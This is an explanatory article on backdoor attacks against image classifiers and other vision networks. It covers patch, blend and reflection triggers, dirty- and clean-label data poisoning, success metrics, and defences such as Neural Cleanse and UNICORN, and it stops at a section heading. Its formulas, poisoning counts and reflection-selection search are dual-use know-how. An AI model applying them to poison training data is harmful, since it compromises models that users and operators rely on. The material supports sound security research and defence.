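# Classic backdoor triggers for image classifiers and their reuse on other vision tasks

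## How a trigger in the training data plants a backdoor

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model so that it works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output the attacker chose whenever the input contains a certain mark. Researchers call the mark a trigger and the altered model a backdoored model. In computer vision, the trigger is a change to an image, such as a small white square in one corner or a faint second picture on top of the first. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack. In one example, a classifier for American street signs identified stop signs as speed limit signs when they had a special sticker on them. Its accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than 1%.

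Most of the early work dealt with classifiers, which assign an image to one of a fixed set of classes, and a handful of the triggers it used became standard. Researchers have since tried the same triggers on networks that remove noise from images, enlarge them, restore faces or find objects. It is not obvious that the triggers should work there, because a backdoor in a classifier only has to change one label, while a backdoor in a denoiser may have to replace the entire output picture.

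### Poisoning, training and use

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It learns from pairs (x, y), where x is an image and y is its label. Training adjusts the parameters until the average error on those pairs, called the loss, is low. Training does not check whether the labels are correct, and the model can learn to use any feature that lowers the loss, whether that is the shape of a bird or an incidental detail of the image.

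To exploit this, the attacker chooses a target label and a function T that puts the trigger on any image. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, use this notation. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey of the field, write T(x; τ), where τ stands for settings such as the position of a patch or the strength of a blend. The attacker then takes some of the clean pairs and replaces each one as follows:

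(x, y) → (T(x), target)

If the target is "bird" and the trigger is a white square, the attacker adds the square to photographs of a frog, a truck and a horse, and relabels each one "bird".

Training then runs as usual on the mixture. The model learns the ordinary task from the clean pairs, which are normally the large majority. The poisoned pairs have little in common except the square, so the easiest way to reduce the loss on them is to associate the square with "bird". Turner and colleagues point out that standard training helps the attacker, because the examples a model gets wrong produce the largest adjustments to its parameters, and the model will at first get a frog labeled "bird" wrong.

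Once the model is in use, the attacker applies T to any new image and the model classifies it as "bird". The model still classifies frogs without the square as frogs, so a user who tests it on clean images sees nothing unusual.

### Who the attacker is

How the poisoned pairs get into the training set depends on what the attacker controls. Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who runs the training. A user who lacks the computing power sends a contractor the training data and the network's architecture, and gets back the trained parameters. The user then tests the model on a validation set the contractor has not seen, and rejects it if its accuracy is too low. As long as the model keeps the specified architecture and passes this test, the contractor can do anything, including adding poisoned pairs, changing the learning rate, or setting the parameters by hand. Gu and colleagues also considered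 a user who downloads a finished model from a public repository and adapts it to a new task.

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied an attacker who can add only a few samples to the training set, as an insider on a data-collection team could, and who knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. In their tests on face recognition systems with around 600,000 training images, about 50 poisoned samples were enough for a pattern trigger to succeed more than 90% of the time.

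Work on other vision tasks uses both assumptions about what the attacker controls. *I2I Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies image-to-image networks, whose output is itself an image, and assumes a malicious provider who trains the network and offers it for download. The provider can choose how much weight training gives to the ordinary task and how much to the backdoor, and the paper compares four ways of setting that balance. *BadRefSR* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attacks reference-based super-resolution, which enlarges an image with the help of a second image of similar content. It assumes an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset but does not control training. A trigger that works for an attacker who controls training might not work for one who only supplies data, so the two papers' results are not directly comparable.

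### Dirty labels and clean labels

The frog with the label "bird" is an example of dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker changes both the image and its label. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes only the image, so the label stays correct. Dirty-label poisoning is simpler and still common. For example, *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) considers only this kind.

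The attack's weakness is that anyone who looks at the poisoned examples can see that something is wrong. Turner and colleagues showed that finding them takes little effort. They poisoned 100 images in a training set of 50,000, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 images they knew to be clean, and used it to rank the whole training set by loss. The 300 or so images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, while a random sample of 300 would have included fewer than one on average.

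A clean-label attack puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so no label has to change. This barely worked when Turner and colleagues tried it with the original patch trigger: only one class exceeded a 50% success rate, even at 25% poisoning. A model can easily classify a picture of a bird labelled "bird" from the bird alone, so training does little to make it learn the trigger. They therefore distorted the images slightly before adding the trigger, enough to make them hard for a model to recognise but not enough to make the labels look wrong to a person. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks, even with such refinements, generally need more poisoned data and succeed less often.

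In an image-to-image task, the "label" is a picture. A denoiser learns from pairs of a noisy image and its noise-free version, and a super-resolution network from pairs of a small image and its high-resolution original. An attacker who wants a fixed output replaces the correct picture in each poisoned pair with a target image unrelated to the input (Jiang and colleagues used a picture of a bug). This is an extreme form of dirty-label poisoning, because every poisoned input is paired with the same irrelevant picture. *BadSR* (2025) criticises earlier attacks on super-resolution for doing this, because it makes the poisoned data easier to detect.

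### Measuring whether the attack worked

Three numbers describe an attack on a classifier. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test images that produce the attacker's chosen result. Clean performance is how well the backdoored model performs on images without a trigger, which for a classifier means accuracy.

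Suppose an attacker poisons 500 of the 10,000 images in a training set, with "bird" as the target class. The poisoning rate is 5%. The test set holds 1,000 images, 100 of which show birds. The backdoored model classifies 930 of the untouched test images correctly, while a model trained without poisoned data classifies 935 correctly, so the backdoor has lowered clean accuracy by half a percentage point. The tester then adds the trigger to the 900 images without birds, and the backdoored model classifies 855 of them as birds. The attack success rate (ASR) is 855/900, or 95%.

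Leaving out the birds follows Turner and colleagues' definition. The formula in the survey by Abbasi and colleagues averages over all test images instead, so a trigger that had no effect would still score close to 10% in this example, because the model recognises birds as birds. The difference hardly matters for a strong attack, but it can make a weak attack's failure look like a partial success.

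An ASR is hard to interpret without the poisoning rate, because poisoning rates vary widely. Chen and colleagues use 50 poisoned samples, less than 0.01% of the data, whereas *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) uses rates between 5% and 50%.

Researchers can still count successful attacks on object detection and segmentation once the attacker has defined success, for example as a missed object or a wrong outline. For image-to-image networks, they usually measure instead how closely the output for a triggered input resembles the target image, and how closely the output for a clean input resembles the correct one. Three measures of image similarity are in common use.

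The oldest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR. It starts from the mean squared error, MSE: subtract the two images pixel by pixel, square the differences and take the average. For images with brightness values from 0 to 255, Horé and Ziou (2010), in *Image quality metrics*, give the formula as

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means the two images are closer. If every pixel is off by 10 brightness levels, the MSE is 100 and the PSNR is about 28 dB. Cutting the MSE to a tenth adds 10 dB. Identical images have an infinite PSNR.

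PSNR does not measure where the errors are or what they look like. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, altered a photograph of Einstein in six ways, each with almost the same MSE, equivalent to a PSNR of about 23 dB. A version that was slightly brighter all over looked fine, while others were plainly noisy or blurred.

The structural similarity index, SSIM, was a response to this problem. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, built it from separate comparisons of brightness, contrast and structure, which in the usual form are simply multiplied together:

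SSIM = l · c · s

The brightness term is l = (2mn + C₁) / (m² + n² + C₁), where m and n are the mean brightnesses of the two images and C₁ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It equals 1 only when the means are equal. The contrast term c has the same form, with standard deviations in place of means. The structure term s is essentially the correlation between the two images, so it is high when light and dark areas fall in the same places. Identical images have an SSIM of 1. In the Einstein example, the brighter version has an SSIM of 0.987 and the version with Gaussian noise has 0.576. These values are much closer to how the images look.

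SSIM can stay high even when a change is visible, which matters for triggers that recolour an image. Wang and colleagues stretched the contrast of a photograph of a boat until the change was easy to see, and the SSIM was still about 0.92. They considered this correct because the structure of the scene was intact. A high SSIM between a clean image and a triggered one therefore does not establish that people would miss the trigger.

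The third measure, LPIPS, compares the features that a network already trained to classify images, such as VGG, extracts from the two images. At each of several layers, the method subtracts one image's features from the other's, weights the differences, squares them and averages over all positions. The LPIPS distance is the sum of the results across the layers. A lower distance means the images are more alike, whereas for PSNR and SSIM a higher value does. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, checked distances of this kind against 484,000 human judgements, most of them about which of two distorted patches was closer to an original. Distances based on network features matched these judgements far better than SSIM and other conventional measures did. The patches were only 64 pixels wide, however, so the test concerned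 fine detail more than the overall impression of a photograph.

The SSIM between a clean input and its triggered version indicates how visible the trigger is, while the SSIM between a triggered output and the target image indicates whether the attack worked. An average of 0.9 for the second SSIM does not mean that nine in ten attacks succeeded, as an ASR of 0.9 would, and a middling average can come from a mix of complete successes and complete failures.

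### The six standard triggers and their newer rivals

Jiang and colleagues took six triggers from the classifier literature. The patch trigger overwrites a small area of the image with a fixed pattern. The blend trigger faintly mixes a second picture into the whole image. The reflection trigger, called Refool, adds a second picture as a reflection, as if the camera were behind a window. The colour trigger shifts the colour of every pixel by the same amount. The filter trigger applies an Instagram-style photo filter. The Gaussian noise trigger adds a particular pattern of random-looking speckle.

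Newer triggers are stealthier than any of these. Abbasi and colleagues describe several families: triggers that a generator network computes separately for each image, slight warps of the image's geometry (WaNet is the best-known example), and small changes spread across its frequency spectrum. Many defences that work against a reusable patch are less effective against triggers that differ from image to image. But invisibility can also make a trigger fragile. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) notes that lossy compression such as JPEG removes the fine detail that many invisible triggers depend on.

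The old triggers nevertheless remain the usual benchmark. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors and found that most evaluations used simple visible patches and dirty labels, which they consider a serious shortcoming. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) still includes patch, blend and reflection triggers among its eight attacks. The old triggers are a reasonable first test of whether a new task is vulnerable at all, because they are easy to build and most can be computed without a model. If they fail, a stronger trigger may still succeed.

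### What it means to reuse a trigger

Reusing a trigger on a new task means reusing the recipe T. The attacker applies T to training data for the new task, and someone trains a new model on the result. A white square should have no special effect on a denoiser trained only on clean data, because the link between the square and the target image exists only in the parameters of a model that learned it. This distinguishes a trigger from an adversarial perturbation, which an attacker computes to fool a model that nobody has tampered with.

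An attacker who reuses a trigger may keep only the kind of change and choose a new strength, or may keep the strength too. Papers do not always make clear which they mean, and versions of the blend trigger, which mixes a second picture into the image, can differ widely. Jiang and colleagues blend in the target image itself at a weight of 10%. Yang and colleagues, who say they tried to replicate the original settings, blend in a cartoon at 5%. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, which takes its settings from a popular toolbox, uses a weight of 20% but blends in only a small white patch. A result for one of these triggers is weak evidence about the others.

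The third possibility is to redesign the trigger for the new task. Jiang and colleagues also did this, for comparison with the six fixed recipes. They started from random noise t and repeatedly adjusted it to bring the network's output for x + t closer to the target image, changing no pixel by more than 15 brightness levels out of 255. Ten ordinary images were enough. To compute this optimised trigger, the attacker needs either the network itself or a good substitute, which the fixed recipes don't require.

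## Patch triggers: overwriting a small area

A patch trigger overwrites part of the image according to the formula

T(x) = (1 − m)·x + m·p

where x is the original image, p is an image of the same size that holds the pattern, and m is a mask, a grid with one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The multiplication works pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the original pixel stays, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. An ordinary patch uses only these two values. On a 32 × 32 photograph, the mask for a 3 × 3 square has nine ones and 1,015 zeros, so the trigger changes less than 1% of the image. Values between 0 and 1 make the patch translucent.

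### Why a small patch is easy to learn

The first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters, often only a few pixels wide, across the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under each filter at every position. A patch overwrites the original pixels with the same pattern in every poisoned image, so a filter whose weights match that pattern gives the same response each time. High contrast makes the response large. By comparison, a bird can face either way against any background, so a network needs many layers to recognise it.

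Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, worked out how strong a trigger must be at a given poisoning rate π. They analysed a linear classifier with one added squared term, which is simple enough to solve exactly. Without the squared term, the strength needed for a successful attack grows in proportion to π^(−1/2) as π falls. If the squared term aligns with the trigger, it detects the trigger, and the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4). Cutting the poisoned data to a hundredth then requires a trigger about three times stronger, compared with ten times for the linear model. Similarly, among neural networks trained on digits and small photographs, a weaker trigger was enough at every poisoning rate for those that could adapt their features. The theory measures strength relative to the natural variation in clean images, which helps explain why one bright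 pixel can be enough if it sits where clean images are always dark. It assumes that the attacker adds the trigger to the image's pixel values, so it only approximates a patch that overwrites them.

Measurements taken during training are mostly consistent with this. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tracked the loss under nine attacks. In every case, the loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones during the first few epochs (passes through the training data). *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) compared a network's main branch with a simpler shortcut branch. After one epoch, the shortcut branch grouped most of the patched images into one tight cluster, while the main branch often still placed them near their true classes.

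Small patches can be an exception. In *BackdoorBench* (2024), the loss on patched images sometimes fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones, although the attack eventually succeeded. The suggested reason is data augmentation, which commonly applies random crops, flips and other changes to each training image. A crop can shift a tiny patch or cut it off.

### The handwritten-digit experiments

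Gu and colleagues first tested their attack on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their network had two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, and classified 99.5% of clean test digits correctly. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and the other was a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They checked that this corner was dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

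Gu and colleagues poisoned the data by adding copies of randomly chosen training images, with the trigger added and the labels changed. In some runs they also had to change the learning rate or batch size to get training to converge, which an attacker who only supplies data could not do.

In the single-target attack, the trigger made the network classify one chosen digit as another. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ordered pairs. With the single-pixel trigger, the error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the normal network's, and for some pairs it was slightly lower. The attack succeeded on at least 99.91% of triggered digits for every pair, with the lowest rate for turning a 1 into a 5.

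The all-to-all attack raised every triggered digit by one, so that a 3 became a 4 and a 4 became a 5. This is a more demanding test. A single-target backdoor can ignore the rest of the image once it detects the trigger, but here the network still has to read the digit in order to give the right wrong answer. It managed this with almost no loss:

| Network and test images | Average error |
|---|---|
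| Normal network, clean digits | 0.50% |
| Backdoored network, clean digits | 0.48% |
| Backdoored network, triggered digits | 0.56% |

The hardest digit was 9, and its error in the backdoored network was 0.99% with or without the trigger.

Gu and colleagues then tested training sets with 10%, 33% and 50% triggered images. More poisoning lowered the error on triggered digits and raised it on clean ones, but 10% was enough for the attack to work. They plotted the first layer's filters and found some that detected only the trigger, both for the single pixel and for the pattern. Their traffic-sign detector had no such filters, probably because its patches appeared at many sizes and angles.

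The digit experiments show that a network needs little to learn a trigger, but the conditions were very favourable. The corner was always empty, even the lowest poisoning rate meant thousands of poisoned images, and the trigger was in exactly the same place at test time as in training.

### Moving, shrinking and dimming the patch

In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020), Li, Zhai and colleagues tested what happens when the patch at test time differs from the one in training. They used CIFAR-10, which contains 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, and poisoned 25% of the training data with a 3 × 3 black-and-grey square in the bottom right corner. With the square in its original place, the attack success rate was 100%. Moving it by two or three pixels cut the rate to below 50%.

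They then changed the brightness of the grey pixels, which had a value of 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Darker values sharply reduced the success rate, but brighter ones did not lower it. So the network responded to any version of the pattern that was bright enough, not just the exact shade.

Changes to the whole image gave a similar result. Li and colleagues switched to a black-and-white square and either flipped each test image from left to right, or shrank it by a few pixels and placed it at random on a black background. The attack success rates on two standard networks were:

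| Change to the test image | VGG-19 | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Left-right flip | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Shrink by 2 pixels and pad | 22.7% | 14.9% |
| Shrink by 4 pixels and pad | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The shrinking test changes the patch's position as well as its size, because the random padding moves the patch. Shrinking a 32-pixel image by 4 pixels leaves a 3-pixel square about 2.6 pixels wide, so the movement is probably most of what weakens the attack. The flip test supports this, since it moves the patch to the other corner without changing its size. Turner and colleagues' symmetrical trigger worked as well after the flip as before it.

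Changes in colour and contrast had almost no effect on the patch trigger in these tests. Random shifts of up to 40% in contrast, brightness or saturation left its success rate at 100% on ResNet-34. Random noise also left it at 100%, even when the noise was strong enough to reduce the network's clean accuracy from about 94% to 36%.

Part of the sensitivity to position comes from how Li and colleagues trained their networks. They added the patch after randomly cropping the images, so it covered the same pixels in every poisoned image. The networks therefore had no examples to show whether the trigger was a square anywhere or only a square in that corner. If an attacker only supplies a poisoned dataset, the victim's augmentation comes after the patch is added and moves it. This may slow learning, as *BackdoorBench* suggests, but should also make the backdoor less dependent on position.

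Li and colleagues' remedy supports this explanation. They flipped, shrank and padded the poisoned images at random during training, and the patch then succeeded 100% of the time under every change in the table. It also worked on printed images photographed from different distances, where the standard version failed. However, success dropped steeply once the test images were shrunk more than the training images had been.

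Physical objects can serve as patches too. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) photographed ten volunteers wearing seven different objects and trained face recognition networks on the pictures, with flips, rotations and shifts as augmentation. At a poisoning rate of 25%, six of the objects, including sunglasses, a bandana and dot stickers, succeeded at least 98% of the time on one network, VGG16. Earrings reached only 69% because these networks rely mostly on the middle of the face. Earrings placed on the face succeeded 99% of the time, while placing sunglasses off the face lowered their success rate from 99% to 81%. A patch therefore has to be in a consistent position that the network can easily use.

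### Recovering a patch from a trained model

Patch triggers are simple, which makes them easy to learn but also possible to find. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that a backdoor is a shortcut to the target class. Getting a model to classify every image as a "bird" normally requires changing a large part of each image, but in a model with a backdoor for that class, changing a few pixels is enough. The method needs the trained model and some clean images, but no knowledge of the trigger or the target class.

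For each class y in turn, the method searches for the mask m and pattern p that minimise

loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), y) + λ·|m|

averaged over the clean images x. Here f is the model, and |m| is the sum of all the mask's values, which for an ordinary patch is its area in pixels. The first term is low when the model assigns the altered images to class y. The second penalises large masks, and the search adjusts λ so that more than 99% of the images still end up in class y. The result is one candidate trigger per class.

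The method then looks for a class whose mask is unusually small. It takes the median mask size and the median distance from that median, known as the MAD, and computes

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

If the median mask covers 100 pixels, the MAD is 20, and one class needs only 12 pixels, that class's index is 88/29.7, or about 3. Any class with a small mask and an index above 2 counts as infected.

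Wang, Yao and colleagues tested this on four models with white-square backdoors and two with triggers from a different attack. All six had an index above 3, while the clean versions all stayed below 2. In the four white-square models, the recovered patch appeared in the right place. In three of them it was also close to the right size (on MNIST, for example, it was 12 pixels against an original 16). In the fourth, a face recognition model with larger images, the recovered patch was 171 pixels against an original 576, because part of the square was enough to trigger the backdoor. A recovered trigger can also help repair the model. One epoch of training on correctly labelled images, some carrying the recovered trigger, reduced the success rate of the original trigger to below 7% in every case.

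The method depends on the trigger being small. When Wang, Yao and colleagues enlarged the square trigger on a traffic-sign classifier, the infected class no longer stood out once the square grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. A trigger that covers the whole image is even harder to detect by size. Blending a second picture into a 32 × 32 image at 10% gives a mask total of 102, against 16 for a 4 × 4 patch, even though the blend may be much fainter. Colour shifts and filters raise a more basic problem, because each pixel's new value depends on its old value, and no fixed m and p can reproduce that exactly.

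Li and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse reduced the success rate of their small square trigger to about 1%, but the rate stayed at 100% when the trigger was a noise-like pattern across the whole image. Small triggers can also escape detection. Wenger and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on models with physical triggers, and it flagged 60% of those with dot stickers but none of those with face tattoos.

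### Searching beyond pixels

Later work kept the idea of searching for a trigger and widened the range of changes the search can express. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, apply the mask after a transformation φ, and then convert the result back into an image:

T(x) = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·p)

If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the ordinary patch formula. With another φ, a filter that alters every pixel may become a small change in the transformed space. The defender does not know which φ to use, so UNICORN trains one neural network to approximate φ and another to approximate its inverse while it searches for m and p.

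A search this flexible could easily find a change that causes misclassification without involving the backdoor, so UNICORN adds constraints. The mask may cover only about 10% of the transformed space, and the altered image must have an SSIM of at least 0.85 with the original. The trigger must also act through a small part of the model's internal activations, and that part must produce the target class regardless of the other activations. Without this last constraint, the recovered triggers' average success rate on one network fell from 94% to 65%.

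Wang, Mei and colleagues compared the two methods on a CIFAR-10 classifier by measuring how often each recovered trigger sent new images to the target class:

| Trigger in the model | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.4% | 99.6% |
| Blend | 90.8% | 99.7% |
| Instagram filter "1977" | 63.6% | 96.5% |
| Instagram filter "Kelvin" | 67.5% | 94.6% |
| Geometric warp (WaNet) | 61.9% | 100.0% |

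Neural Cleanse did almost as well on the blend as on the patch, even though a blend covers the whole image. Its search can find a working substitute when the trigger is a fixed overlay. It did much worse on filters and warps, which its formula cannot express. But these figures measure only whether the recovered trigger works. To flag the model, Neural Cleanse would still need the mask to be unusually small.

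## Blend and reflection triggers: overlaying a second image

Unlike a patch, blend and reflection triggers change nearly every pixel a little. A blend lays the same picture over every image, while Refool uses many different pictures and makes each one look like a reflection.

### The blend formula

Chen and colleagues defined the blend trigger as

T(x) = α·k + (1 − α)·x

where x is the original image, k is a fixed picture of the same size, called the key pattern, and α is the blend ratio, a number between 0 and 1. This is the patch formula with a mask that equals α everywhere.

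A pixel with a brightness of 200 in the original image and 50 in the pattern becomes 0.1·50 + 0.9·200 = 185 at α = 0.1, which is 15 levels darker. At α = 0.2 it becomes 0.2·50 + 0.8·200 = 170, which is 30 levels darker. The change is α·(k − x), where α is the blend ratio, k is the pattern's brightness and x is the original's. Doubling the ratio therefore doubles the change, and a pixel that already matches the pattern does not change. No pixel can change by more than 255·α, which is about 25 levels at α = 0.1 and 51 at α = 0.2.

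The size of the change depends on the original image, but the term α·k is identical in every poisoned image, so the network can learn to associate that term with the target class.

### A cartoon and random noise on faces

Chen and colleagues tested the blend on about 600,000 video frames showing the faces of 1,283 people. They trained their main model, a nine-layer convolutional network called DeepID, from scratch. Without poisoning, it identified 97.83% of the test faces correctly. They tried blending in a Hello Kitty cartoon and a grid of random pixel values, which closely resembles the Gaussian noise trigger.

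For each attack, they blended the pattern into some face images from outside the training set, labelled them all as one randomly chosen person, and added them to the training data. They counted a triggered test image as a success only if the network gave the target person a probability above 0.85. They also varied the blend ratio separately for training and test images. Some of their attack success rates were:

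| Pattern | Training ratio | Poisoned images | Test ratio 0.1 | Test ratio 0.2 | Test ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 37.3% | 83.0% | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 577 | 93.0% | 99.9% | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 115 | 24.2% | 75.4% | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 577 | 83.7% | 99.6% | – |
| Random | 0.1 | 115 | 3.4% | 38.5% | 68.9% |
| Random | 0.1 | 577 | 28.0% | 85.9% | 99.9% |
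| Random | 0.2 | 115 | 1.8% | 53.7% | 97.4% |
| Random | 0.2 | 577 | 6.8% | 75.0% | 100.0% |

In the best-known result, 115 poisoned images gave a success rate of over 97% with the random pattern, using a blend ratio of 0.2 in training and 0.5 at test time. With a ratio of 0.2 for both, the rate was only 53.7%. The 115 images were about 0.02% of the dataset but a much larger share of the target class. The dataset averages about 470 images per person, so 115 more would make up about a fifth of an average person's images.

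The network learned Hello Kitty from much fainter blends than it needed for the random pattern. With 115 poisoned images blended at a ratio of 0.02, which changes no pixel by more than about five brightness levels, the attack reached 83% success at a test ratio of 0.2. However, Chen and colleagues found the random pattern hard to notice at a ratio of 0.2, while Hello Kitty was clearly visible as a watermark.

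Clean accuracy stayed above 97% with up to 577 poisoned images. With 1,154, it fell to 95.59% for the cartoon at a training ratio of 0.02, but only to 97.22% at 0.05. Accuracy with the random pattern was also lower at the smaller ratio, at 96.91% for 0.1 and 97.72% for 0.2. Fainter triggers probably reduce accuracy more because the marked faces are hard for the network to distinguish from clean ones.

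A different pattern never activated the backdoor, so the network had learned to recognise one particular picture rather than any overlay.

The network also affects which pattern is easier to learn. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on VGG-Face, a 38-layer network. Its first 37 layers came from clean training on another face dataset, so the poisoned data affected only the last layer. The cartoon became harder to plant, needing 1,154 poisoned images for 92.7% success at blend ratios of 0.05 in training and 0.2 in use, whereas 230 had given 95.7% on DeepID. The random pattern became far easier to plant, with 11 images giving 99.86% success at ratios of 0.2 and 0.5.

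### Faint in training, stronger in use

An attacker has good reason to use different blend ratios for training and testing. Someone may look through the training data, so the poisoned images should look normal. At test time, the attacker supplies the image and may only have to fool the model.

A stronger trigger works because it pushes the image further in the direction the network has learned to detect. Suppose one part of the network computes a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights w. For a blended image, the sum is

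w·T(x) = α·(w·k) + (1 − α)·(w·x)

If the weights match the pattern, w·k is large, while w·x is usually small. The sum then grows almost in proportion to α. A network trained at α = 0.05 must respond to a small sum, and blending at 0.2 makes that sum about four times as large. At α = 1 the image is the pattern itself, and the poisoned DeepID models always classified the bare pattern as the target person. This is only a sketch, since real networks are not linear, but it predicts the direction of the effect correctly.

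Training on a strong trigger and then attacking with a weak one fails because the training doesn't require the network to respond to the weak one. With 577 poisoned images and the random pattern blended in at a ratio of 0.1 at test time, the attack succeeded 28.0% of the time after training at 0.1 but only 6.8% after training at 0.2.

*BackdoorBench* reports similar behaviour on CIFAR-10, with blend ratios from 0.01 to 0.4. Test triggers stronger than the training trigger tended to work and weaker ones tended to fail, but only when the training ratio exceeded 0.05, at a poisoning rate of 5%. Below that threshold, the network presumably learns no backdoor for a stronger trigger to activate. The threshold varies, since DeepID learned the cartoon trigger at a ratio of 0.02.

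Chen and colleagues blended a picture of glasses into the eye region of the training faces at a ratio of 0.2, then used it at full strength in the test images, as if the person were wearing them. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of over 90%. Black-framed reading glasses needed about ten times as many, perhaps because they cover less of the face.

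They also tried real glasses on five volunteers. Digitally edited images alone were not enough, so they had to add real photographs of other people wearing the glasses to the training data. With 20 such photographs and 20 edited images, the sunglasses worked in every test photograph of two volunteers. For the other three, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned images.

### How persistent a blend is

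A blend trigger can affect a model after very few poisoned images. *TARE* (2026), which compares defended models with control models, measured how often models assigned triggered images to the target class. The rate was 2.6% in models never exposed to the blend. Training on one poisoned image made no difference, but three raised the rate to 5.8% and ten raised it to 13.4%. For the patch trigger, ten poisoned images raised the rate only from 0.77% to 0.86%.

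The blend is also harder to remove. In *BackdoorBench*, most defences dealt easily with the patch but did much less well against the blend, on all four datasets. How much less well depends heavily on the experiment, as three common repairs show. Fine-tuning continues training on a small set of clean images. Fine-pruning first deletes neurons that seem unimportant for clean images. Neural attention distillation, or NAD, fine-tunes a copy of the network and then trains the original to match the copy's internal activation maps. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, introduced NAD and compared it with the other two. The success rates that remained after each repair were:

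| Repair | Li, Lyu and colleagues | *TARE* |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 36.6% | 87.5% |
| Fine-pruning | 93.6% | 13.0% |
| NAD | 4.0% | 67.6% |

The same repair ranked last in one set of tests and first in the other. Li, Lyu and colleagues used a random pattern at a blend ratio of 0.2, a poisoning rate of 10% and a small network. They suspected that the network's last convolutional layer had too few neurons for pruning to separate the backdoor from the ordinary task. *TARE* used *BackdoorBench*'s version of the blend and averaged its results over eight models. A defence that removes one blend from one network may therefore fail with a different blend or network.

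### Modelling a reflection

A blend looks artificial once it is strong enough to notice, and the attacks above also rely on wrong labels. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, tried to avoid both problems with Refool. A photograph taken through glass often contains a faint image of something on the camera's side of the glass, so an overlay of this kind need not look suspicious. Their formula is

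T(x) = x + x_R ⊗ k

Here x_R is the picture to be reflected, and ⊗ is convolution, the same sliding weighted sum that a convolutional network computes. The convolution kernel k (not the key pattern of the blend formula) is a small grid of weights that determines how bright, blurred or doubled the reflection looks.

Liu and colleagues modelled three physical situations and drew the settings at random from fixed ranges:

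| Situation | Kernel | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection in focus | A single number α | α from 0.05 to 0.4 |
| Reflection out of focus | A Gaussian blur of width σ | σ from 1 to 5 |
| Thick glass | Two pulses a distance δ apart, with strength set by α | α from 0.15 to 0.35, δ from 3 to 8 |

When the reflected object and the main subject are at a similar optical distance, both are sharp, and the kernel only dims the reflection. A reflection adds light without fading the scene behind it, so it can only make pixels brighter. With α = 0.1, a pixel of 200 under a reflected pixel of 50 becomes 200 + 0.1·50 = 205, whereas the blend would darken it to 0.9·200 + 0.1·50 = 185.

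More often, the camera focuses on the subject and the reflection is blurred. The blur kernel's weight at distance d from its centre is then proportional to exp(−d²/(2σ)²), so a larger σ spreads each point of the reflection over a wider area.

Thick glass produces a ghost because light reflects off both its front and back surfaces. The camera records two copies of the reflection, slightly shifted and unequal in strength, so the kernel has two non-zero weights, one for each copy.

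Liu and colleagues compared the three types of reflection on German traffic signs. Attacks succeeded 87.3% of the time with in-focus reflections, 90.5% with blurred ones and 90.3% with ghost reflections. A random mixture of the three had the highest success rate, 91.7%, and the highest clean accuracy, so they used it in their main experiments.

### Choosing reflections that work

Some pictures make poor triggers because the reflection is too small or faint for the network to learn. Liu and colleagues therefore searched for good ones by trial and error. They started with 5,000 random photographs from PascalVOC, a public collection of everyday scenes, and gave each one the same score. They then repeated these steps:

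1. Take the 200 photographs with the highest scores (in the first round, a random 200).
2. Add each one as a reflection to one training image, and train a model on the result.
3. Add each reflection to validation images from the other classes. Its new score is the number of images that the model assigns to the target class.
4. Give every photograph outside the 200 the median score, so that untested photographs can replace the weaker half of the current set.

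The search found effective reflections within nine rounds. Each round requires training a new model, so the search is much more work than choosing a cartoon, but the attacker only has to do it once. Liu and colleagues ran the search on German traffic signs with one network, ResNet-34, then reused the same 200 photographs on the other datasets, including faces and everyday objects, and against a different network, DenseNet.

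The attacker doesn't need the victim's data or model for the search, but still has to get poisoned images into the victim's training set.

### Why the labels can stay correct

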